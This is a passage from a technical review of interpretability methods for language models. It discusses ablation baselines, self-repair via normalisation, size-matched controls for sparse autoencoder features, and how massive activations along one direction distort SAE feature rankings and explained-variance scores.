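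A backup head can produce the same numbers. Suppose the first head again adds 1, nothing cancels it, and a second head adds 0.6 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head again lowers the logit by 0.4, but in the normal run that head did supply the full 1. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing what the later components contribute before and after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons do most of the erasing in MLPs, but that these neurons differ between prompts, so the result of a check on one prompt may not hold for another.

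Later layers can also add to the damage from replacing a head's output. If the correct token's logit falls by more than the head's positive direct effect, Rushing and Nanda call the excess downstream breakage. This may happen because the original output was useful to later layers, or because the replacement causes errors in them. Repair and breakage have opposite signs, so they can cancel in an average of the logit change over many tokens.

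### Compensation by normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair. In this model, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer read the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda worked out what it does. If S is the normal divisor and S′ the divisor after the ablation, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

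Ablation usually shortens the residual stream, so S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term raises a positive logit by scaling up everything that remains. For example, suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks until S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, because the 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

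The same formula shows when a helpful head will appear harmful. With these values, ablating any head that contributes less than about 0.29 raises the correct logit. Ablating a head that contributes 0.2, for instance, raises it by about 0.1, so the head appears to suppress the answer.

This kind of repair multiplies all the logits by the same factor (apart from any constant terms). It makes the model more confident in the tokens it already favoured, without changing the order of the possible next tokens or restoring any information. The rescaling by itself therefore changes a measured logit, or the gap between two logits, but not accuracy.

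The amount of rescaling depends on the baseline. Let a last-layer head write c = m + e, where m is its mean and e the variation around it, and let r be the rest of the stream. Let V be the variance of c and κ the average of r · e, so κ is positive if the head's variation tends to point the same way as r. Expanding the squared length of r + c before and after each replacement gives the following average reductions in squared length.

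| Replacement | Average reduction in the squared length of the stream |
|---|---|
| Zero | 2κ + V + \|m\|² + 2m · (average of r) |
| Mean | 2κ + V |
| Resampled | 2κ |

Resampling replaces a head's output with a vector of the same typical length, so the residual stream shrinks only because the new vector isn't aligned with the rest of the stream. Mean ablation also removes the length that came from variation in the head's output. Zeroing removes the mean output too, so it shortens the stream most, unless the mean points strongly against the rest of the stream.

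Rushing and Nanda's measurements for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M follow this order. On the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in 90.66 per cent of cases under resampling, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. They suggest that a head with a large direct effect usually points the same way as other components because several of them promote the same correct token. This would make κ positive. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Zero ablation didn't have such a strong effect on every head they examined.

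They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects overall. To isolate its contribution, they ablated a head and fixed the outputs of all later components at their normal values, once with the normalisation divisor also fixed and once with it free to change.

Zero ablation therefore distorts the measured importance of a large component in two opposing ways. It moves the component further than mean ablation typically does, which tends to exaggerate its importance. It also causes normalization to scale up the rest of the stream, which can hide the loss of a useful contribution. If a head's output is 20 per cent as long as the whole stream and at right angles to the rest of it, removing the head multiplies everything else by about 1.02. If the output is 50 per cent as long, the factor is about 1.15, which would add more than 2 to a logit of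 15. Rushing and Nanda chose their two Pythia-160M heads because the rescaling was clear in them, so we can't tell from their results which distortion is usually larger.

### When a large component has a small ablation effect

Suppose a head writes one of the longest vectors in its layer, but ablating it barely changes the output. This may be enough for someone who wants to shrink the model. The model can do without that head on these inputs, whether the head did nothing useful, another head took over, or normalisation made up the difference.

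A small ablation effect is not enough to show what a head does in a normal run. If the ablation replaced the head's output with a mean or an optimised constant, the model may still depend on the constant part of that output, which zero ablation would test. Holding later components and the final normalisation divisor at their normal values tests for compensation, but it measures only the direct effect, because it also removes the influence the head normally has through later layers. Averaging the size of the change at each token, as well as the signed change, shows whether gains on some tokens cancel losses on others.

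Ablating components together can reveal dependence that single ablations miss. Bair and colleagues compared two exhaustive searches in Llama-3.1-8B. In one, they zeroed each head separately and took the five with the largest effects. In the other, they removed the most damaging head, retested all the remaining heads, and repeated this until they had removed five.

| Skill | Drop after removing the five largest single effects | Drop after removing five heads chosen in sequence |
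|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Programming | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing on request | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

For all four skills, the sequential search found a set of five heads whose removal did more damage than removing the five with the largest individual effects. Some heads must therefore matter more once others are removed than their individual effects suggest, or else the heads with the largest individual effects overlap in what they do.

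## Sparse autoencoder features compared at equal activation size

When Su and colleagues zeroed massive activations, they found no other coordinates large enough to use as a control. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are easier to match, because one SAE has thousands of them and many have similar activations. If two features with equally large activations have different effects, something other than size must explain the difference.

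### How to match features for size

To remove an SAE feature, one subtracts its contribution from the residual stream:

h′ = h − f d

Zero-ablating a feature subtracts fd from the token's vector h, where f is the feature's activation at that token and d is its direction. This moves h by a distance of f|d| and leaves everything else in h unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If ablating two features moves h by the same distance, any difference in effect comes from how strongly later layers respond to each direction.

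The features have to have equal activations at the tokens where the experimenter removes them. If the control feature is inactive there, removing it does nothing, however large its activation is elsewhere. Their direction vectors also have to be the same length, which is guaranteed only if the SAE fixes all the lengths at one.

Guo and colleagues controlled for size by dividing each effect by the length of the edit. Unlike matching sizes, this assumes that the output changes in proportion to the edit, which isn't true when the stream lies in a stable region.

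### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, controlled for activation size when studying features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" in different capitalisations. They selected features using the 20 tokens that activated each one most. A feature qualified if its second-highest activation was at most 70 per cent of its highest, at least 60 per cent of the 20 tokens were forms of the same word, and the top token was a whole word. In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified, 91 per cent of them in the first layer. These features tended to have higher peak activations than others, so activation size could plausibly explain any effect they had.

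For the ablations, Cho and colleagues selected features by direction instead. They computed the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and every token embedding. They kept a feature if its highest similarity was above 0.2 and stood out from the second highest more clearly than it did for 99 per cent of the features in that layer.

They then removed each single-token feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and measured the change in the logit of that feature's token. The controls were random features from the same SAE, excluding single-token ones, whose average activation when active was within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls.

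Cho and colleagues compared 7,200 single-token features in Gemma-2-2B with controls at the same positions, using SAEs from two families, GemmaScope and BatchTopK. They report the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither group tends to do more damage and 1 if the single-token feature does more in every pair. The correlation was 0.56 to 0.70 overall, 0.27 to 0.43 among the quarter of features with the lowest activations, and 0.69 to 0.83 among the quarter with the highest.

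The results for Gemma-2-2B fit a pattern in which activation size scales an effect that depends on the feature's direction. Suppose each unit of activation of a single-token feature adds 0.01 to its token's logit, while each unit of a control adds 0.001. Removing them at an activation of 5 lowers the logit by 0.05 and 0.005, and at an activation of 50 by 0.5 and 0.05. The gap is ten times as wide at the higher activation, although the ratio is the same. If size alone determined the effect, removing features from either group would do equal damage at every level of activation.

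However, a control matched on average activation may be inactive at the positions where the single-token feature is active, since most SAE features are inactive at most tokens. The controls' median effect on the logit was −0.00006 in Gemma-2-2B and zero to five decimal places in Gemma-2-9B. The medians could be this small because positive and negative effects balanced out, or because the controls were mostly inactive. If the controls were mostly inactive, the experiment would show that removing a single-token feature has an effect, but not that it has more effect than an equally large displacement.

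The choice of output also favours the single-token features. Cho and colleagues selected features that point towards a token's embedding and measured the logit of that same token. There is no particular reason to expect a random feature to affect that logit. The logit is also a poor guide to the model's overall performance, because a word such as "Manhattan" is rarely followed by itself. The median effect was small, at −0.0024 or −0.0050 in Gemma-2-2B, depending on the SAE.

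Cho and colleagues tested whether alignment with the embedding explained the result by choosing new controls whose directions were as close as possible to the same token's embedding. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average and the single-token features by 1.91, so most of the effect there may come from alignment. Closely aligned controls were scarce, and these were selected by direction, not by activation, so neither experiment matched both properties.

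Results also differ between SAE families. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with a GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE. Cho and colleagues also estimated the rank of each feature's token directly from the residual stream at the layer where they removed the feature. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 62 to 71 per cent of GemmaScope features in the two Gemma 2 models, but for 96 to 98 per cent of LlamaScope features in two 8-billion-parameter models.

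Some of these differences may come from differences in activation size, because features were matched on size within each SAE but not between SAEs. In one type of SAE, the designer fixes how many features can be active at each token. When that number rose from 25 to 100 in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average fall in the logit shrank from 0.152 to 0.036. With more features active, each one may carry less of the vector. But in another type of SAE, the number of active features made no clear difference.

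### Matching the length of the whole edit

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, matched displacement more directly. They studied whether a model uses the same features when it writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) as when it answers directly. They ran each question both ways and used an SAE to find the features active at the answer position in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

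As a control, they removed other features active at the same position, picking them at random until their combined contribution was about as long as that of the shared features. They also removed as many features as there were shared ones, picking those with the largest activations. The table gives the average fall in probability on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Shared features | Largest features | Other features of matched length |
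|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The matched control did much less damage than the shared features, which suggests that the length of the edit doesn't explain their effect. But the largest features did as much damage as the shared ones, so activation size still predicted very well which features mattered.

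The two selections probably contain many of the same features. Llama-3.1-8B had on average 18.7 active features per question, of which 13.5 were shared, so the 13.5 largest must include at least 8.3 shared ones. Only 5.2 other features remained for the control, and they would have to be unusually large to match the combined length of the 13.5. If the match often fell short, the control was too weak, and some of the difference in the table comes from size.

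Wang and colleagues also separated out the features that were shared on more than 90 per cent of questions. Gemma-2-9B had 23 of these on ARC-Easy. Removing only those 23 lowered the answer's probability by 0.83, removing the other shared features lowered it by 0.61, and removing all the shared features lowered it by 0.88. In Qwen3-8B, removing the features above the 90 per cent threshold lowered it by only 0.19, while removing the other shared features lowered it by 0.97, as much as removing all the shared features.

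The damage in Gemma-2-9B might therefore shrink considerably under mean ablation, whereas most of the damage in Qwen3-8B would probably remain.

### Features chosen by a probe, by gradient and at random

Tiwari and colleagues removed five sets of 16 features from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, counted how many true-or-false answers flipped, and measured the relative shift in the truth probe's output. They did not match the lengths of their edits, but their results still help to separate size from function because the larger edit had the smaller effect.

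| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High rank by both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features chosen by probe alignment alone took away 13.9 per cent of the residual stream's norm. Removing the features that ranked highly on both measures took away only 5.7 per cent but flipped twice as many answers, or nearly five times as many per percentage point of norm removed.

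Selecting features by gradient alone worked poorly, probably because some features with steep gradients are close to zero on these prompts. The most effective set came from a small optimisation that gave every feature a weight between 0 and 1 to find a few whose activations, multiplied by their alignment with the probe, reproduced the probe's output. Only three of the 16 features in this set were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. Because this method favours active features, a larger displacement may explain some of its advantage.

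Removing more features didn't always flip more answers. Among the features that ranked highly by both measures, removing 96 flipped 31 per cent of answers, but removing 126 flipped only 10 per cent. The additional 30 pushed the model's preference in the opposite direction from the first 96, so removing them undid much of the effect.

The table also shows that what the probe decodes differs from what the model uses. The features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output more than three times as far as the features that ranked highly by both measures, yet flipped half as many of the model's answers. The probe's direction does affect behaviour, since removing it entirely from the stream flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, but most of the features closest to that direction contributed little to this effect.

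### Ranking by contribution instead of activation

If neither a unit's activation nor its gradient is enough alone, one can multiply them to get the unit's contribution. This is the same kind of first-order estimate as in attribution patching, usually with a baseline of zero. Unlike the size of an activation, a contribution can be negative, so it distinguishes strongly active units that support an answer from those that oppose it. But with a zero baseline, a unit that always adds the same amount to the output can still rank near the top.

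Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They mostly used integrated gradients, a refinement that averages the gradient over several steps between a baseline input and the actual one. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the units' contributions and another on their activations, and each found groups of units that tend to act together. For each image class, they picked the group most correlated with it, ablated the group's most prominent units, and compared the drop in accuracy on that class with the drop on another class chosen at random.

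In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, groups based on contributions gave more specific effects and needed fewer units to eliminate a class. Ablating 2 per cent of the units greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but had little effect on other classes.

The evidence from ViT-B, a vision transformer, is more relevant here because it includes the residual stream. Selecting units by contribution again produced more specific effects than selecting them by activation, especially in late layers. In the deeper half of the network, ablating the groups chosen by activation hurt other classes more than the intended one, even though activations correlated better with the intended class there than in earlier layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that some strongly active coordinates represent a class while making the model less likely to predict it. Arad and colleagues found a related mismatch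 in Gemma-2, where features that track the input well often have little effect on the output.

Contributions are estimates of ablation effects, so one would expect them to predict those effects better than activations do. The more useful finding is how much worse activations did in late layers. All of this evidence comes from vision models. For language models, Melander and colleagues measured only computing time. In Gemma-3n, multiplying activation by gradient took about 0.7 seconds per input, and integrated gradients took about 8 seconds.

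### Information in the size itself

Activation size can also carry information about the text. In several GPT-2 and Pythia models, a classifier can often identify Japanese, Spanish or all-capitals text from the distribution of residual stream values, without their coordinates. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, the most extreme values alone give slightly better predictions than the full set.

A classifier outside the model can read information that the model never uses. For example, a classifier can measure the length of a token's vector directly, but the next block receives only a normalised copy of the vector. To find out whether the model depends on length, one has to change the length.

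In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) altered the vector at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M. They either changed its length and kept its direction, or rotated it in a random direction and kept its length. They chose the angle so that both changes moved the vector equally far. Most vectors had lengths between 15 and 25. With a displacement of 1, changing the length raised the loss by 0.009, while rotation raised it by 0.368. With a displacement of 5, the increases were 0.70 and 3.76, respectively.

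Normalisation explains why rotation does more harm, although changing the length still alters how much later additions count.

On a grammar test the order was reversed, and changing the length reduced accuracy more than rotation did. The model had to give a sentence with correct subject–verb agreement a higher probability than an incorrect one, which it normally did for 89.5 per cent of pairs. With a displacement of 5, accuracy fell to 69.1 per cent when the length changed and to 87.9 per cent under rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that length helps the model make fine grammatical judgements.

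A simpler explanation may be that Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten vectors. If the two sentences of a pair sometimes received opposite changes, the difference in treatment could outweigh the small difference in probability that the test relies on. They also found different patterns in models that use RMSNorm, so the result may not apply to the Llama and Qwen families.

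## How one dominant direction distorts rankings of sparse autoencoder features

In several models, the SAE features that raise the loss most when ablated are among the least likely to reappear in a second SAE trained on the same activations, although one would expect the second SAE to find them too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the single direction in which massive activations point.

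### How often important features recur

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match in the other run. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B.

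Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of ten models, usually with five random seeds each. Their TopK SAEs keep at most the 64 largest feature activations at each token and don't penalize their size. To measure a feature's importance, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction of the stream, set the feature to zero in that reconstruction, and recorded the rise in loss. They then counted how many of the 50 most important features had a match in another run, again with a threshold of 0.7.

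The table compares this with PC1's share of the variance, where PC1 is the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features that recur | 50 most important that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
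| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In the five most affected models (GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythias), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. Among 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have no match. In the two Gemma models, the most important features recurred more often than the rest, as expected.

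The problem mostly affects the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 150 most important features, 45.8 per cent recurred, about the same share as in the whole SAE. But researchers usually start at the top when they trace circuits or look for features to edit.

Gemma differs from the other models in many ways besides its PC1, so comparing layers within one model gives better evidence. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93 per cent of the variance, and 8 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred. At the last layer, PC1 accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and 96 per cent of the top 50 recurred.

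### Why one direction holds most of the variance

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that when one token vector in a prompt is much longer than the others, a single direction accounts for most of the total squared length of the vectors. A few extreme tokens can also make one direction account for most of the variance, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. In GPT-2, about 1.4 per cent of tokens have very large norms.

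PC1 becomes dominant during training, when early feed-forward blocks also begin to write massive activations. In a trained Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5 per cent of the variance at the embedding and 93 per cent after the fourth layer. In untrained copies, it accounts for about 5 per cent at every depth.

### Two features that cancel

An SAE could represent PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several features that each point mostly elsewhere, as long as their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. Suppose the SAE has to reconstruct a vector of length 56 along PC1 using two features of length one. Each feature has a component of 0.28 along PC1, and their components along a second, perpendicular direction are 0.96 and −0.96. If both features have an activation of 100, each contributes 28 along PC1, and their perpendicular contributions of 96 and −96 cancel.

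| What the experimenter removes | Left along PC1 | Left sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 0 |
| The first feature | 28 | −96 |
| Only its part along PC1 | 28 | 0 |
| Only its sideways part | 56 | −96 |
| Both features | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first feature halves the reconstruction's component along PC1, but it also leaves 96 units of the second feature's component perpendicular to PC1 uncancelled. The reconstruction then points about 74 degrees away from its original direction. Removing only the first feature's component along PC1 shortens the vector without turning it, so the next block's normalisation would undo the change.

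A second training run could use a sideways direction at right angles to the first run's. It would reconstruct the signal just as well, but its features would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with those of the first run. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct a signal that lies entirely along one direction. The proof shows that this kind of instability is possible in that case, but not how common it is in SAEs trained on real activations.

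The trained SAEs contain features like these. Each SAE has 38 to 106 features moderately aligned with PC1, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Tiles make up about 1 per cent of the features in use, and at most 2.6 per cent of them recur in another run. Depending on the model, they account for 2 to 66 times their share of the total ablation damage, and this ratio is lowest in the Gemma models. Five of the ten SAEs also have one or two features that point closely along PC1, and these recur in every run. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, where a pair of features with opposite directions consistently reconstructs most of PC1.

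### Testing where the damage comes from

To find out which part of a feature matters, Delisle and Tan ablated each of the 50 most important features in three ways, removing its whole contribution, only the part along PC1, or only the part outside PC1. In GPT-2, the 50 separate increases in loss added up to 4.83 for whole features, 0.06 for the parts along PC1 and 4.71 for the parts outside it.

Removing only the part outside PC1 reproduced 97.5 per cent of the damage in GPT-2, and 88 to 100 per cent across GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These ablations leave the reconstruction of PC1 intact, so most of the damage can't come from losing PC1. The figure was lower in Pythia-6.9B (78 per cent) and Llama-3.1-8B (71 per cent), so the part along PC1 may matter more in those models.

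The test is weaker evidence for cancellation specifically. An ordinary feature with no component along PC1 would also score 100 per cent, and the two Gemma models scored slightly above that. Delisle and Tan measured cancellation directly in a larger group of features unusually well aligned with PC1. They added up the squared lengths of the features' separate contributions outside PC1 and divided by the squared length of their combined contribution. A ratio near 1 means little cancellation. Random sets of features scored 0.89 to 0.99, while the aligned group scored from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen. Broken cancellation is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the damage, at least in Qwen.

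The models still depend on PC1 as a whole. The next table shows the loss after replacing the component along PC1 with its average over all tokens or its average at the same position in the text.

| Model | Normal loss | Average over all tokens | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
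| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2 and Llama need a large value at the right position, but they work almost as well when that value is a constant. In Pythia and Qwen, massive activations also occur at later tokens, whose positions vary with the text, so per-position averages preserve them less well. PC1 can therefore be very important to a model even when losing it accounts for little of the damage from ablating a single tile.

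### Which baselines give unstable rankings

Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking with mean ablation and two kinds of resampling. Marginal resampling replaces a feature's activation at every token with a random draw from all the values the feature takes, including zeros. Support-preserving resampling keeps the zeros and replaces each positive activation with another of the feature's positive values. The table shows how many of the 50 most important features recur under each method. The last column gives PC1's share of the variance, excluding the first token of each text.

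| Model | Zero | Mean | Marginal resampling | Support-preserving resampling | PC1's share without first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 83.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 39.5% | 8.0% | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 50.5% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 99.7% |

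Zero ablation, mean ablation and marginal resampling give similar results because they do nearly the same thing to a rarely active feature. Suppose a tile has an activation of 100 at 1 per cent of tokens and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation lowers the activation from 100 nearly to zero where the tile is active. Marginal resampling replaces the 100 with zero 99 times out of 100. All three methods therefore break the cancellation between the tile's sideways part and other features. Marginal resampling also occasionally puts 100 at a token where the tile should be inactive and no other feature cancels its sideways part.

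Support-preserving resampling keeps the tile active. If its positive values are always close to 100, a typical draw might be 98. In the two-feature example, this leaves only about 2 units sideways instead of 96. Resampling the tile then does little damage, so it falls in the ranking and features that recur more often take its place. Component A, which had a large mean and a small variance, showed the same reversal in the earlier comparison of baselines. Here the relevant mean and variance are those of the feature's positive values.

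GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B probably differ because of where their massive activations occur. Without first tokens, PC1's share of the variance falls from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2, so its tiles must be active mainly at the first token, where the residual stream varies little. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 still has 92 per cent of the variance without first tokens. Its tiles are probably active at a wider range of tokens and values. If a draw replaces 100 with 60, about 38 units remain sideways, so even this gentler replacement can break the cancellation. Drawing the replacement from similar positions in the text raised recurrence in Pythia-1.4B only to 42.5 per cent, so position explains only part of the variation.

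The contrast with Gemma also depends on the measure of importance. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradient times activation, summing the absolute values over tokens, 16 per cent of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 92 per cent under zero ablation.

### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan propose a fix called bypass. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before the model uses the reconstruction. The model still receives the signal used for attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to represent it. In the models where important features had recurred less often than average, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

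Bypass also improved the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the residual stream with the standard SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.115, compared with 0.065 for the bypass SAE. At tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features to represent PC1, so bypass frees most of them for other information. The bypass SAE has one extra number per token, the amount along PC1. When Delisle and Tan reduced its active features to 63 to compensate, it kept 99 per cent of the improvement in Qwen and 68 to 80 per cent in three other models.

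A simpler repair, which needs no retraining, is to leave out of the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of the features in use, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recur. Some increase in recurrence is inevitable, because the filter removes features already known not to recur. But the new top 50 also recur more often than the average feature, which the filter doesn't guarantee.

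In GPT-2, the filter lowers the average ablation effect of the top 50 features from 0.0966 to 0.0130, a drop of 87 per cent. The original ranking is the right one for identifying which features can't be zeroed safely in this particular SAE. But it is a misleading guide to what the model computes, because much of a tile's effect depends on how one training run happened to divide up PC1.

A penalty on activation size also helps. In the two-feature example, the activations total 200, whereas a single feature along PC1 would need only 56, so the penalty favours the single feature. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1 per cent. However, the number of features moderately aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and most of them now recurred. The SAEs therefore still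 split PC1 across many features, but did so more consistently between runs.

### Steering with the corrected ranking

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings help control the model's behaviour, since a feature can recur without being useful. They took sentences where the verb should be "is" or "are" and chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking. They copied those features' activations from a version of the sentence whose subject was switched between singular and plural. An edit succeeded if it changed which verb the model preferred and the same edit from a sentence with a different non-subject noun did not.

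| Model | Original top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features | Top 50 after bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The original rankings probably failed because tiles have nearly the same activation in both versions of a sentence, so copying it from one to the other changes little. The corrected rankings did better, but most edits still failed in the three affected models. In Pythia-160M, where the edits changed only the last token, every ranking scored zero. In a related experiment on indirect object identification, no ranking exceeded 3.3 per cent success except in GPT-2, where the filter raised success from 0.4 to 12.3 per cent.

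The repairs also had little effect on text classifiers that used the features as inputs. Their average accuracy over four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model tested.

### Why explained variance can hide a large error

SAE developers often report the share of variance that a reconstruction explains. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let U be the unexplained fraction. The total is a weighted average:

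U_total = w × U_PC1 + (1 − w) × U_outside

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989, so everything outside PC1 has a weight of about 0.0011. The SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. It leaves 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained, but this adds only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the total. The reported score is therefore 99.96 per cent. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would still score 99.89 per cent.

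| Model | Total variance explained | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE scores far better than the Gemma SAE on total variance explained, but it misses more of the variance outside PC1. Bypass lowered the unexplained share of Qwen's variance outside PC1 from 33.0 to 21.8 per cent, but raised total variance explained only from 99.96 to 99.98 per cent.

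### Where the effect is weaker

The training texts had at most 128 tokens each, so first tokens made up an unusually large share of the data. Longer texts can make PC1 much less dominant. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share in Pythia-160M fell from 88 per cent with 128-token texts to 33 per cent with 2,049-token texts.

Many public SAEs also avoid the misleading variance score because their developers normalise the activations or leave out extreme tokens. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 is typically 2 to 5 per cent higher than the total unexplained share. In Gemma Scope 2, it is typically about twice the total unexplained share.

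Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, seem to find the opposite in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs and compared stable features, which recurred in nearly every run, with unstable features, which recurred in almost none. Removing random sets of stable features raised the loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The two results are compatible because a random sample reflects the average unstable feature, while an importance ranking picks out the extremes. About 1,600 of the 16,384 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAE, or 10 per cent, were unstable. Delisle and Tan found about 65 tiles in their GPT-2 SAEs, and doubling the number of features did not produce more. If Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs had a similar number of tiles, most of their unstable features would not be tiles.

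Removing PC1 doesn't solve feature instability in general either. Across all features in use, recurrence was between 44 and 68 per cent with bypass, about the same as without it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs span much the same lower-dimensional space, even though the individual directions differ. Much of the remaining instability may therefore have a similar cause, with each run learning different features to describe the same part of the residual stream.

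## Which features that persist across layers carry function

A feature can stay active through many layers even if no block uses it, because a vector in the residual stream lasts until some block removes it. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that a feature has a function.

### Why features persist by default

Each block only adds its output, F(Norm(h)), to the stream. If that output has no component along a direction d, the stream contains as much of d after the block as before, whether or not the output depends on how much of d was in the stream. To remove a feature, a block must detect the feature's vector and add its negative to the stream.

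Elhage and colleagues found hints of this kind of clean-up in trained models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and seem to write back the negative of what they read. Clean-up would be useful because the stream has limited space. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding MLPs together typically have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

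Features that persist across layers can make a model's computation look more complicated than it is. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case, spanning five layers, in which two features combine to form a third and all three then stay in the residual stream. Separate SAEs at each layer would learn 13 features in total, and most arrows in the resulting causal graph would connect a feature to its own copy at the next layer.

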